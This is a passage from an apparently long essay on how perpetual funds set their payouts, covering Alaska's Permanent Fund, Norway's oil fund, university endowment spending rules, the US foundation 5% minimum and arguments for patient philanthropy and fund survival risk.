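Alaska pays people directly from its Permanent Fund. Voters created the fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution to set aside at least a quarter of mineral royalties and similar income. The state may use the principal only for investments that produce income. The amendment doesn't protect the earnings, which go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, that legislators can spend by a simple majority.

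Since 1982 Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to almost everyone who has lived there for a full year. The state's original plan would have paid longer-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). The formula that replaced it takes 21% of the fund's total net income over five years and sets aside half of that for dividends. Net income includes a gain on an investment only when the fund sells it, so the dividend depended partly on when managers chose to sell.

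Averaging over five years did not make the dividend steady. It was $331 in 1984, $1,964 in 2000, $846 in 2005 and $2,072 in 2015. The payments were still popular. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, about 83% said no.

Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so the collapse in oil prices that began in 2014 left it with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula does not guarantee anyone a payment. Legislators have to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

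In 2018 the legislature passed a second rule, which limits the total that the state can take from the fund. The limit started at 5.25% of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six financial years, and fell to 5% from mid-2021. Legislators left the old dividend formula in law and didn't say how to divide the money between dividends and public services. They have argued over the split almost every year since.

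Each resident received $992 in 2020 and $3,284 in 2022, when high oil prices had raised state revenue and the state added an energy payment. In 2025 each received $1,000, although the old formula would have paid nearly four times as much. Less than a fifth of the roughly $3.8 billion that Alaska drew from the fund for that budget year went to dividends. The rest went to the state government, which now gets more of its general revenue from the fund than from oil. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise to restore the full dividend, but legislators had not paid it by 2025.

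A payout to everybody was supposed to give the fund many defenders, as a waqf's many beneficiaries did. In Alaska, the recipients defended the dividend itself, and they lost to people who wanted schools, roads and no income tax. Both sides could have used the principal, but neither touched it, probably mostly because the constitution protects it. Legislators have also kept to the 5% limit so far, even though they could repeal it as easily as they passed it.

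Because the constitution protects only the principal, several years of bad markets could empty the earnings reserve while the fund still holds tens of billions of dollars that nobody may spend. The fund's trustees have asked for a constitutional amendment that would merge the two accounts and cap withdrawals at 5% of the total. This would allow payouts to continue through years of poor returns, but legislators could then spend part of the principal, which the constitution now forbids.

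### What each rule preserves

About 80% of the Norwegian fund's growth since the start of 2024 came from investment returns, according to the ministry, but that figure understates the importance of oil. In most years, more petroleum money has gone into the fund than has come out for the budget. Oil has in effect covered the transfer to the budget, and the fund has reinvested its entire return, even though Norway appears to spend almost 3% of the fund a year.

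Without the oil money, the fund would grow by about 0.3% a year in real terms. A 3% real return on 21,268 billion kroner is 638 billion, which leaves 59 billion after a payout of 579 billion. The guideline would therefore preserve the fund's purchasing power, provided the 3% forecast is right. Vargas reports an average real return of about 4% since 1998, which would leave more room. But Tangen calls the returns of the past 15 years "largely luck", and they are a poor basis for a higher payout.

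Under the guideline, the fund would not keep pace with the economy. If the mainland economy grows by 1.5% a year and the fund earns 3%, keeping pace would limit the payout to 1.5% of the fund, or about 320 billion kroner, which is little more than half of what Norway spends now. The fund would also shrink by about 2.6% a year relative to an owner who earned the same return and reinvested everything. New oil money, worth about 2.5% of the fund in 2026, hides this for now but will dwindle as the fields run down.

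Alaska's payout already has to come from returns, because new royalties add less than 1% to its fund in a typical year. A draw of 5% of the fund's average past value is usually about 4.5% of its current value, because the average lags behind a growing fund. If Alaska earned the 4% that Norway has averaged, its fund would slowly lose purchasing power. The state constitution would not prevent this, because it protects only the dollar amount of the principal. Legislators can top up the principal for inflation from the earnings reserve, but in some years they have chosen not to.

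Neither Norway nor Alaska has tried to maintain a share of the world's wealth, and Stoltenberg rejects a similar goal. *Må komme alle til gode* (Skurdal, 2026) quotes with approval an article in which he wrote that the guideline has always been a rule for spending money. He argued that the aim should be to maximise the welfare of the Norwegian people, now and in the future, rather than the wealth of the state. A finance minister who argued the opposite would probably soon lose the job. To keep up with patient accumulators, a state fund would need voters to accept, election after election, a payout well below what the guideline allows.

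## Setting the payout of a university endowment

The trustees of a private university never face an election, so they might find it easier than Norwegian or Alaskan politicians to hold the payout down. But they have much the same conflict of interest, because most members of American endowment boards are also trustees of the university that spends the money. Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010) report in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* that the university's president sits on the investment committee of more than two thirds of endowments.

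For a long time, trust law let universities spend only what it counted as endowment income, which excluded gains in share prices. They could therefore raise the payout by switching to shares with higher dividends. Once universities began to buy many shares, they needed a definition of income that didn't depend on what the fund owned.

### Tobin's rule and its critics

In 1974 James Tobin, who taught at Yale, called trustees "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". He said they should assume that the university is immortal and treat every generation equally. He therefore defined a fund's income as the amount they can spend each year for ever, after inflation. Campbell and Sigalov (2020), in *Portfolio Choice with Sustainable Spending*, treat this passage as the classic statement of the idea.

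According to Brown and colleagues, this requires trustees not to discount the future at all. Trustees also shouldn't spend more now because they expect future gifts or because tuition income has fallen. When the fund permanently gains or loses money, they should change yearly spending only by the amount that money would earn in a year. At a real return of 4%, a permanent loss of 100 units should reduce yearly spending by 4.

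The legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked in 1990 why universities have endowments, and found fairness between generations an "unpersuasive" reason. If incomes grow by 2% a year, students fifty years from now will be about 2.7 times as rich as today's, so it is hard to see why fairness obliges today's students to save for them.

Hansmann thought there were better reasons for a university to have an endowment. It can carry the university through bad years, protect its reputation and intellectual freedom, and pass on values that the present generation prizes. He added that the usual spending rules serve most of these purposes badly. For example, a reserve for bad years should pay out more in a bad year, but a fixed percentage pays out less. The hope of passing on values is closer to a patient founder's motive than Tobin's aim is, since even a fund that follows Tobin's rule perfectly will hold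 a shrinking share of all wealth if other owners reinvest more.

In *Endowment Management Based on a Positive Model of the University*, Hoxby (2014) tries to supply the purpose that Hansmann found missing. She compares a university to a venture capitalist because it puts money and expertise into students and research that a bank couldn't judge, and some of the beneficiaries later repay it with gifts. The endowment holds this money until the university reinvests it in knowledge, and has no purpose of its own. Donors give part of the money as endowment because this limits what the university can do with it. A university that can spend a gift only on chemistry has a reason to keep good chemists, which reassures the next person who funds chemistry there.

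Hoxby argues that trustees should compare the best research and teaching they could fund now with what the same money would earn in the market, and then with what it could do for research and teaching later. She says no formula that ignores those opportunities makes sense, and rejects rules like spending 4.5% of a three-year average. But she doesn't want spending to change abruptly, because building up expertise quickly is expensive. If a field looks likely to flourish in twenty years, starting a few unproductive projects now may be cheaper than hiring a whole department then.

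Gilbert and Hrdlicka (2017) make a similar case in *Why are University Endowments Large and Risky?*, using their employer, the University of Washington, as an example. Its endowment of about $3 billion paid out roughly $150 million a year, while new gifts brought in $250 million. They argue that if good research attracts gifts, spending on research may do more for the university's future than saving. That depends on how many of the gifts would have arrived anyway, which they don't estimate.

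Hoxby concludes that a university whose investments keep growing faster than its research and teaching has probably made a mistake, though a patient founder would want that growth. Her method also requires trustees to value things like deciphering a lost Greek tragedy, and she acknowledges that universities don't make these calculations. In practice, the people best placed to estimate these values are the ones who would spend the money, so a crude percentage payout has the advantage of not depending on their enthusiasm.

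### What smoothing does after a loss

In surveys cited by Avery, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2024) in *Endowment Spending Rules*, about three quarters of institutions said they spend a target percentage of the endowment's average value over several years, usually three. Some of the richest universities use a hybrid formula that Stanford introduced. At Yale, this year's spending is 80% of last year's plus 20% of what the target rate would give, adjusted for inflation. Amherst College gives last year's spending a 70% weight and bases the other 30% on a three-year average, which smooths the payout twice.

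Suppose an endowment has been worth 1,000 units for years and pays out 5%, or 50 units. If its value then falls to 750, a plain 5% rule cuts spending at once to 37.5. Under a three-year average, the trustees take 5% of the average of 1,000, 1,000 and 750, which is about 45.8. Under an 80/20 hybrid, they add 80% of last year's 50 to 20% of 37.5 and get 47.5.

Smoothing gives a university time to adjust and avoids unnecessary cuts if prices soon recover. If they don't recover, the extra spending comes out of the principal. The table assumes that the fund doesn't rebound but earns a steady 5% after inflation from then on.

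| Rule | Spending just after the fall | Where the fund settles | Where spending settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 5% | 37.5 | 750 | 37.5 |
| Three-year average | 45.8 | 737 | 36.8 |
| 80/20 hybrid | 47.5 | 687.5 | 34.4 |
| Keep spending 50 | 50 | 0, after about 28 years | 0 |

The three-year average costs the fund only about 13 units, because the old values drop out of the average after two years. The hybrid costs 62.5 units, because the trustees spend 10 units more than the fund earns in the first year, 8.4 in the second, about 7.1 in the third, and less each year after that until the excess is negligible.

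A long slump is worse. If the fund earned nothing for ten years after the fall, a plain 5% rule would leave about 449 units and the hybrid about 379. The hybrid's payout rate would climb to 6.8% during the slump because spending would fall more slowly than the fund. Dybvig (1998) warns of this danger for a payout rule based on a five-year average in *Using Asset Allocation to Protect Spending*, and adds that fifty good years on the American stock market don't prove it can't happen.

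Some institutions let spending rise with inflation as long as it stays within a band, such as 3% to 7% of the fund. In the example, spending would stay at 50 for three years. Then the payout would hit the 7% ceiling, and the fund and the spending would both shrink by about 2% a year. A ceiling above what the fund can earn only slows the loss of principal.

In a long rising market, smoothing also leads trustees to spend a smaller share of the endowment than they intended. Amherst's investments gained 53% in the financial year 2020–21, according to tax filings that Avery and colleagues reproduce, and its endowment grew by 47% to $4.3 billion. The next year the college increased its spending from the endowment on scholarships and programmes by only 14%, so that spending fell from 4.7% of the fund to 3.6%.

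### Why spending the average return shrinks most funds

Trustees who follow Tobin need a forecast of the fund's real return, and many would use the average. In most cases, paying out the average return slowly shrinks the fund.

A fund that gains 20% one year and loses 10% the next has an average return of 5%, but it turns 100 units into 108, which is growth of only 3.9% a year. Growth is lower than the average return because the loss applies to a larger sum than the gain did. Economists call the 5% the arithmetic average and the 3.9% the geometric average. The typical growth rate is approximately the average return minus half the square of the volatility, which is the standard deviation of yearly returns. This fund's volatility is 15%, so the formula gives 5% minus 1.1%, or about 3.9%.

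If trustees pay out 5% of such a fund every year, its median real value falls by about 1.1% a year, to about 57% of its starting value after fifty years. The average across all possible outcomes is still 100%, because a few lucky funds grow enormously and offset the losses of others. If returns are independent from year to year and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, only about 30% of funds will have kept their real value by then, and about 45% will have lost more than half of it.

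Mork, Harang and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic spending and portfolio decisions with a soft social norm*, report a proof by Dybvig and Qin that a fund that spends its expected return will almost surely be exhausted eventually, even though its expected value never falls. In this example, fewer than one fund in twenty would still have its original value after 500 years, and the median fund would have less than half a percent of it.

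Dybvig had earlier compared the usual calculation to betting the whole endowment on a horse race at fair odds, which also preserves capital on average. His example is a fund with an average return of 10%, volatility of 30%, inflation of 3% and a payout of 4.5%. By the usual calculation, the fund's real value grows by 2.5% a year. But volatility lowers compound growth by about 4.5 points, so the fund's typical real value falls by 2% a year.

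The remedy is to spend no more than the geometric average return, about 3.9% in the first example. The median fund then keeps its value, but half of all funds still end up smaller than they began. A trustee might reasonably want better odds. An 80% chance of keeping the fund's real value after fifty years would require a payout of about 2.1%.

Even these figures depend on trustees knowing the average return. Dybvig cites a study of stock markets from 1921 to 1996, in which American shares earned 4.3% a year after inflation and the average across all countries studied was 0.8%. A founder who extrapolates from American history is relying on one of the best-performing markets. Mork and colleagues describe a further problem for Norway, where the government bases spending on the fund's value in kroner. If exchange-rate swings tend to reverse, good years in kroner tend to be followed by bad ones,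 and spending the expected return shrinks the fund even on average.

### A rule that never cuts spending

Dybvig proposes choosing the investments and the payout together. Trustees would put enough in safe, inflation-protected bonds to cover current spending for ever, and invest the rest in shares. They would never cut spending, and would raise it only when it would otherwise fall below a set share of the fund.

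Suppose safe bonds earn 3% after inflation and the minimum payout is 1.5% of the fund a year. A fund of 1,000 units starts by spending 15 a year, holding 500 units of bonds to cover this and putting the other 500 in shares. If the shares lose half their value, the fund falls to 750 but can still spend 15 a year for ever. If they double, the fund grows to 1,500, the payout rises to 22.5, and the trustees move 250 units from shares into bonds to guarantee it. After a long run of gains, the fund would still be far behind one that reinvested everything, as would a fund paying a fixed sum that trustees keep resetting.

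The drawback is that the first payout is only 15 units, while a typical university would spend 50. No safe plan could start above 30, because guaranteeing that much would require the whole fund. Dybvig also considers letting spending fall by up to 5% a year. This allows a much higher first payout, but in his test on post-war American data the results looked almost the same as those of an ordinary smoothed rule.

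Mork and colleagues calculate what a firm floor under spending would require in Norway. In 2022 the oil fund was worth about $1.3 trillion and supplied $30 billion to the budget. Guaranteeing that sum forever at a safe return of 2.5%, which they consider generous, would take about $1.2 trillion in safe bonds. They prefer a softer rule that lets spending fall below what people are used to, treating this as painful but not unbearable. The best policy in their model is nearly the opposite of universities' payout formulas. The fund spends much less than its expected return and makes cuts larger than the losses that prompt them, with some smoothing when spending is close to the accustomed level.

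### How a payout rule pushes a fund towards risk

In standard theory, an investor who is free to spend capital keeps the same share of wealth in risky assets whether safe bonds earn 3% or nothing. Campbell and Sigalov show that this changes if the investor has to spend exactly the expected return. When safe returns fall, an impatient investor would like to spend some capital now and have less later, but the rule forbids it. The investor can then raise today's payout only by buying riskier assets with a higher expected return, and later trustees bear the added risk.

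Their simplest formula shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose trustees are moderately averse to risk and discount the future by 5% a year, while shares earn 5 percentage points more than safe bonds, with volatility of 18%. If bonds earn 3% after inflation, the trustees put about 38% of the fund in shares and pay out 4.9% of the fund a year. If bonds earn nothing after inflation, they put 51% in shares and pay out 2.5%. If they had kept only 38% in shares, they could have paid out only 1.9%.

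The same formula is awkward for Tobin, because the less trustees discount the future, the fewer shares they hold, and trustees who barely discount it would keep almost everything in safe bonds. Gilbert and Hrdlicka reach a similar conclusion from a different model. A fund that buys shares and pays out their expected return gives today's students the reward for taking risk and leaves later students to bear the losses if it goes badly. Yet universities that claim to treat generations equally keep on average more than 75% of their endowments in risky assets.

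The history fits Campbell and Sigalov's account only loosely. The real yield on twenty-year inflation-protected American government bonds fell from almost 4% in the late 1990s to below zero in 2020. Over those years, most of the endowments and state funds they examined moved further into risky assets, although Singapore's GIC did not. Many universities were also imitating Yale, whose large private and unusual investments had done very well, and they might have imitated it at any interest rate.

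A founder can reduce the pressure to take more risk by basing the payout on the fund's geometric average return. Extra risk then raises the permitted payout by less, and beyond some point lowers it. Campbell and Sigalov give this rule more weight because a payout based on the arithmetic average lets the fund dwindle.

### What universities do in practice

Brown and colleagues studied about 200 American universities that award doctorates, using surveys from 1986 to 2009. They compared universities of the same type in the same state and year, some of which had lost more money than others. Under a formula based on past values, this year's gains or losses should have no effect on this year's payout. That was roughly true for gains, but when an endowment lost 10%, the university cut that year's payout by about 8%, or by nearly 11% under the strictest comparisons.

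So the universities broke their own payout rules to preserve the principal. This fits neither Tobin's smoothing nor the idea of an endowment as a reserve for bad years. The researchers call it "endowment hoarding". Their best evidence is that the pattern came entirely from universities whose endowments were within 10% of their value when the current president took office. Presidents apparently don't like to leave behind a smaller fund than they inherited.

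The paper, titled *Why I Lost My Secretary* in an early version, found that the cuts extended to staff. When a university lost endowment money equal to 10% of its yearly budget, its number of tenured and tenure-track professors fell by 2.9% by the end of that year and by a further 6.1% the year after. The numbers of secretaries and maintenance workers fell by about as much, but the number of administrators didn't change.

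This is partly good news for a patient fund, because it suggests that some trustees will protect the principal without a court forcing them to. But they protected only the endowment's value at the time the president took office, and only when the fund was near that value. A president whose endowment has since doubled has no such reason to limit spending, and the protected value resets with each new president.

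Avery and colleagues used tax filings, which should be more reliable than surveys, to study the 187 private colleges with the largest endowments per student from 2008–09 to 2021–22. Each year, on average, these colleges earned 7.3% on their investments before inflation, received gifts worth 3.3% of the endowment and spent 5.1%, including administrative costs. About 85% of the endowments grew faster than inflation, including all of those that started above $2 billion, which also earned higher returns.

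Without gifts, the average endowment would have grown by about 2.2% a year, while colleges' own costs rose by 2.5%. New donors covered the difference, much as oil money does in Norway, which helped colleges pay out 5% and still grow their endowments. A perpetual fund with a single founder would have to pay out less.

In the year to June 2024, the colleges in the main annual survey of university endowments earned 11.2% on average and paid out 4.8%. Over the ten years to that date, they earned an average of 6.8% a year, or about 4% after inflation, which is less than they were paying out.

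Universities also change their rules often. Avery and colleagues cite a study of surveys from 2003 to 2011, in which only half the institutions kept the same rule throughout and about a quarter changed their rule or target rate in any given year. Even so, a simple hybrid formula fits most colleges fairly well. The researchers estimated a formula for each college and ran it forward from 2009. For 83% of the colleges, the result was within 10% of the actual endowment in 2022. The test is lenient, since they estimated many of the formulas from the same years, but it suggests that trustees mostly spend by habit. The average college in the well-fitting group put a weight of about 53% on last year's spending, well below Yale's 80%.

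### A ceiling on payouts and a tax on endowments

American law leaves trustees a good deal of freedom. Every state except Pennsylvania has adopted a model statute, the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act. Under the act, trustees should try to preserve an endowment's value over the long run, but they may now spend from a fund that has fallen below the original gift. Some states added an optional clause that presumes a university has acted imprudently, unless it can show otherwise, if its spending in one year exceeds 7% of a fund's average value over at least three years.

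Gilbert and Hrdlicka argue that this ceiling makes universities hoard. A university that finds an excellent project needs about $14 of endowment for every $1 it wants to spend that year. (They say $20, which would match a ceiling of 5%.) It therefore builds up a large endowment and invests it in risky assets to make it grow. They add that the ceiling stops universities from drawing on their endowments in a crisis like the one in 2008.

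The ceiling is probably too high to explain much. The colleges in the tax filings spent about 5% on average, so most had room to spend more and chose not to. In the example where the endowment falls from 1,000 to 750, the three-year average is still 917, so the university could raise its spending from 50 to 64 units (7% of 917) right after the crash without triggering the presumption. The clause also doesn't apply to money that a university itself chose to set aside as endowment, about 30% of the total at those colleges. The clause could still block a single very large project, such as a new laboratory, at a university whose endowment came almost entirely from donors.

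In 2017 Congress imposed a 1.4% tax on the investment income of private universities with more than 500 students and more than $500,000 of assets per student. A law signed in July 2025 kept that rate for universities with at least $500,000 per student but raised it to 4% above $750,000 and 8% above $2 million, for tax years beginning after December 2025. The law also exempts universities with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students, which spares some rich small colleges.

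For a fund that earns 7% before inflation and sells enough each year to realise all its gains, an 8% tax costs about 0.56% of the fund annually. After fifty years, the fund would be about 24% smaller than an untaxed one with the same payout. To preserve the same real value, trustees would have to cut a 4.5% payout to about 3.9%.

The tax also gives universities a reason not to accumulate. If a university with $1.9 million per student grew its endowment by a little more than 5%, its tax rate would double, which it could avoid by spending more or admitting more students. Campbell and Sigalov noted in 2020 that a growing endowment can attract "unwelcome attention". Unlike Parliament after Thellusson's will, Congress has not limited how long universities can reinvest, but it now taxes those with the most wealth per student at a higher rate.

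## Deciding whether to spend or accumulate: charitable foundations

American universities may reinvest as much of their endowment returns as they like, although the richest now pay more tax on them. But federal law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets every year. These charities usually get their money from one person, family or company and make grants to other charities. A founder who wants a foundation to accumulate has to find out how much the law allows and whether the money would do more good later than now.

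### The 5% rule

In 1965 a US Treasury report described foundations that had built up large assets while giving little away. Klausner's *When Time Isn't Money* (2003) explains that officials were troubled because donors took their tax deductions immediately, while charities might wait many years for the money. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 therefore made foundations distribute the greater of their net income or 6% of their assets. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*, a history by an association that opposes higher payouts, legislators expected foundations to earn 8% a year with inflation at 2%, so they set the minimum at the expected real return, which would just preserve a foundation's purchasing power.

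The forecast was badly wrong. Real market returns were negative in the 1970s, and in 1976 Congress lowered the minimum payout from 6% to 5%. But until 1982, foundations still had to distribute all their income if it came to more than 5%. With inflation at 10%, a foundation whose bonds paid 12% had to give away the full 12%, most of which only made up for rising prices. Since 1982, foundations have been able to reinvest whatever they earn above the minimum. For anyone who wants to accumulate, that change probably matters more than the lower minimum.

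Suppose a foundation has $10 million of investments and earns $1 million on them. It may first set aside 1.5% of the investments as cash. It then takes 5% of the remaining $9.85 million, which is $492,500, and subtracts the 1.39% tax on its investment income, which is $13,900. That leaves $478,600 it has to distribute, or about 4.8% of its investments. The regulation, which Tax Notes reproduces, subtracts the tax, though Philanthropy Roundtable adds it in the same example. A foundation that distributes too little owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and another 100% if it doesn't make up the difference within 90 days of being told to.

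Grants count towards the minimum, as do salaries, travel and other reasonable running costs. The cost of overseeing investments does not, according to Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns*. Foundations have until the end of the following year to make each year's payments. They can also set money aside for up to 60 months for some major projects and carry forward any payments above the minimum for five years, according to the IRS guide *Taxes on failure to distribute income*.

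The biggest gap in the rule is the donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. A foundation can meet its minimum payout by paying into one of these accounts, which have no minimum of their own, so the money can stay invested for decades. Philanthropy Roundtable says foundations rarely do this. Two senators introduced a bill in 2021 to stop such transfers from counting toward the minimum, but Congress didn't pass it.

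### What foundations actually pay

Most foundations pay the minimum or slightly more. *Foundation giving is up—but what about the payout rate?* (Sato, 2026) reports on a survey by Candid, which collects data on charities. Of 288 independent foundations, 142 paid out between 5% and 5.4% in 2025. The median has been 5% for five years, while the average has ranged from 6.7% to 7.5% because some foundations pay far more. Only 8% of the foundations Candid approached responded, but tax returns show similar payout rates. The IRS's *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2022* (2026) puts the median at 5.71%.

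Some of the largest foundations pay out less than 5% of their assets a year. *Many Large Private Foundations Fail to Pay Out 5% of Assets* describes an analysis of the 40 largest foundations by John Seitz, who tracks foundations' investments. Of the 36 with enough data, 17 averaged under 5% over five years. This doesn't necessarily mean they broke the law, because, as with Alaska's fund, a payment based on past values is a smaller share of a fund that has since grown. The MacArthur Foundation, an exception among large foundations, promised to pay at least 6% after the federal government cut its funding for charities, and paid 7.1% in 2025, according to Arcot (2026), in *Philanthropy's best-kept secret*.

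Foundations earned an average of 7.1% a year from 2013 to 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Bipartisan Plan to Raise the Foundation Payout Rate* (2025). That is a little over 4% after inflation, so a typical foundation paying out 5% of its assets a year would have shrunk slightly in real terms without new gifts. But the total assets of American foundations have grown about three times as fast as the economy since 1985. Much of this growth came from new gifts, which made up about two thirds of foundations' revenue in 2022.

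### Closing by a fixed date

Some founders don't want their foundations to last forever. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, helped pay for about 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural American South. In a 1929 essay he argued that perpetual endowments outlive their purposes and make trustees too cautious, and that later generations can be trusted to meet their own needs. He told the trustees of his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and they closed the fund in 1948.

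The Gates Foundation has also moved toward spending its endowment. When Klausner wrote in 2003, it was paying out about 5% a year from an endowment of $24 billion, although Bill Gates had said he would spend all of it to distribute an AIDS vaccine if scientists developed one. In May 2025, Gates announced that the foundation would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045. He said that too many urgent problems needed the money now.

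A foundation with 100 units that earns a real return of 5% can pay out 5 a year forever, or pay out about 8 a year for twenty years and then close. Closing gives the present generation 60% more but leaves nothing for anyone after the twentieth year. It also gives the staff less time to drift away from the founder's aims.

Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how much later benefits count. Two McKinsey consultants had argued for faster spending by discounting future grants, as an investor discounts future profits. Klausner applies their method to a soup kitchen. At a discount rate of 15%, 1,095 meals served in 48 years' time are worth about one and a half meals today. He sees no reason a person's hunger should matter less because it comes later. This is a good answer to the consultants, but it doesn't address Rosenwald's worries about obsolete purposes and complacent trustees.

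The legal scholar Brian Galle raises a different objection to slow spending in *Pay It Forward?* (2016). He argues that tax law encourages philanthropic wealth to accumulate, because donors can deduct a gift in full however long the foundation waits to spend it. A perpetual foundation may still be worth having, but on this view other taxpayers bear part of the cost of the delay.

### Trammell's case for waiting

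In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), the economist Philip Trammell goes further than most defenders of perpetual foundations. He concludes that patient donors, who care as much about a benefit in two hundred years as about the same benefit today, should usually invest most of their money instead of giving it away.

In a podcast interview, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…*, Trammell explained that a donor should compare the return on investments with the yearly rise in the cost of doing a given amount of good. The cost rises because people get richer, and an extra dollar helps a rich person less than a poor one. But most investors would also rather have money sooner, so they won't lend or invest unless the return compensates them for waiting. If the return is 6% and the cost of doing good rises by 4%, a donor who doesn't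 mind waiting can do about 2% more good for each year of delay.

Small differences like this add up over centuries. In Trammell's example, investments earn 4.4% a year and people's incomes grow by 2%. After 279 years, each dollar has become about 165,000 dollars, and a typical investor in a rich country is about 250 times as rich as today. If a dollar's benefit falls in proportion to the recipient's income, giving the money to that investor would do about 660 times as much good as giving the original dollar to a similar investor now. Trammell calculates that this is just enough to beat giving the dollar to the world's poorest people today. He uses the example to show that waiting could be better even if poverty disappeared in the meantime, not to recommend giving money to the rich of the future.

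Later donors would probably find much better uses for the money. A donor two centuries ago could not have known about insecticide-treated bed nets, or even that germs cause disease. Waiting also lets a donor hold out for an unusually good opportunity, and Trammell thinks it would be a coincidence if the best one ever were available this year.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, replies that donors could give the money to poor people now and let them invest it. If the recipients would rather spend it, a donor who invests it instead of giving it to them is overruling their preferences. This objection is strong against a donor who wants to help those particular people, but weaker against Trammell, who gives equal weight to their descendants, because the descendants have no say in how their ancestors spend the money.

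In 2020, Trammell accepted that if transformative AI was coming soon, donors might have a brief and very important chance to influence how it goes, and should spend a lot right away. If it was further off, he thought its effect on the decision was unclear, because AI could also raise investment returns or make property safer, which would favour waiting. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which by his own reasoning strengthens the case for spending early on AI risk.

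### Why a patient donor might let others pay first

Donors rarely fund a cause alone. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who support the same public good, such as medical research, but differ in patience. In the simplest versions, impatient funders do all the spending early on, and patient ones do all of it later.

A two-decade example shows why. Suppose an impatient funder has 60 units of money for a research programme and a patient one has 40. Money earns no interest, and the benefit in each decade is the logarithm of that decade's total spending, so each extra unit does less good than the one before. The impatient funder counts second-decade benefits at half their value, and so wants about 67 of the 100 units spent in the first decade. It has only 60, so it spends them all in that decade. The patient funder wants 50 units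 spent in each decade. Because the impatient funder already spends 60 in the first, the patient funder saves all 40 of its units for the second.

This benefits the impatient funder, who can spend more freely now if they expect a patient partner to pay for the future. Trammell calls this a "first-mover advantage". But a small donor can still gain a great deal from patience. If impatient funders provide nearly all the money for a cause and spend it down over decades, a small sum that arrives at the end can do far more good than it would today. In the model, the gain from acting patiently, relative to spending on a less patient schedule, typically grows without limit as the patient donor's share of the initial money approaches zero.

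This works only if the other funders stay impatient, the cause remains worth funding, and the money survives. The model also fixes in advance how much each funder will give in total, so an impatient donor who sees a large reserve building up can't respond by giving less and spending the money on themselves. Trammell uses the model to question laws that set a minimum payout, because they would force patient donors to spend when, in their view, others are already spending too much.

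### Twelve thousand years at 2%

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier taken the argument to an extreme. In a passage that begins the post *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, he pointed out that an investment earning 2% a year for 12,000 years would grow by a factor of more than a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros), even after adjusting for only a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone receives the money. He concluded that people who don't rush to invest this way can't care much about the distant future.

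Hanson's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fund lasts 12,000 years is less cautious than it sounds, because it implies a yearly risk of less than 0.06% that the fund is dissolved, diverted or ruined. The writer Gwern Branwen replied under the post that the real risk is far higher, citing an estimate that 99% of businesses and other organizations fail within a century. At that rate, a fund would have a 1 in 10^240 chance of lasting 12,000 years.

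Branwen also cited historical evidence. Very few waqfs survive, and he knew of no surviving endowed institution from the Greco-Roman world. Most Buddhist institutions in India disappeared too. He also argued that large fortunes attract people who try to take them, as happened to the Catholic Church in England, which owned perhaps a quarter of the country before the Crown took its property.

A 99% chance of failure per century means a yearly risk of about 4.5% (4.6% as a continuous rate), which cancels nearly all of a good return. A fund that earns 5% a year and reinvests everything grows about 131-fold in a century, but if it has only a 1% chance of surviving that long, its expected value is 1.3 times the founder's gift.

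Expected values can also mislead in the other direction. With a 2% return and a 1% yearly risk of losing everything, the fund's expected value after 12,000 years is about 10^51 times its starting value, but the chance that any money is left is about 4 in 10^53. Nobody should plan around a result that depends on such a remote possibility, and the economy might not be able to grow that much anyway.

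### How often endowed funds fail

The 99% estimate is unsourced and probably too high for endowed funds. Most businesses must compete and pay wages out of sales, but a fund supported by its investments can suspend its programmes for a few years and survive.

Cizakca's records from Bursa are better evidence, because they follow actual endowments. The survival of cash waqfs there implied a yearly loss risk of about 1.6%. Trammell guessed 0.5% a year, including drift from the original purpose, after what he called a "cursory look" at foundations and religious orders that were meant to last and had fairly clear values. His figure is probably too low, because institutions that lasted are much easier to find than those that vanished.

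The table shows what each estimate would mean for a fund that earns 5% after inflation and reinvests it all.

| Evidence | Yearly loss risk | Chance of lasting a century | Expected growth over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen's estimate for organizations | 4.5% | 1% | 1.3-fold |
| Cizakca's cash waqfs | 1.6% | 19% | 25-fold |
| Trammell's guess for long-lived institutions | 0.5% | 61% | 80-fold |

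A change in the law can quickly end many funds. Philanthropy Roundtable cites a report that almost 5,000 American foundations, about 15% of those that existed in 1969, had given up their status by 1974, or roughly 3% a year. The association blames the 6% payout requirement, but the 1969 act also brought other restrictions, and the IRS notes that older foundations had special transitional rules. Some of the money presumably went to other charities, so the founders' purposes may have outlived their foundations.

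Trammell makes a related point in his reply to Branwen. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance of a conquest or revolution that seizes every endowment in a region. Each fund then has a little under a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years, and the chance that any of them lasts that long is no higher. We therefore learn little more from the failure of thousands of waqfs than from the failure of one, if the same event ended them all. Branwen answered that failures are failures however they are grouped. The record is bad, as Branwen says, but Trammell is right that counting closures makes it look more conclusive than it is.

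Uncertainty about the risk of loss also somewhat strengthens the case for accumulating. If a founder thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 4.5% or 0.5%, the fund has about a 31% chance of lasting a century, compared with about 8% at a constant risk of 2.5%, the average of the two.

### Franklin's gifts and Burt's trust

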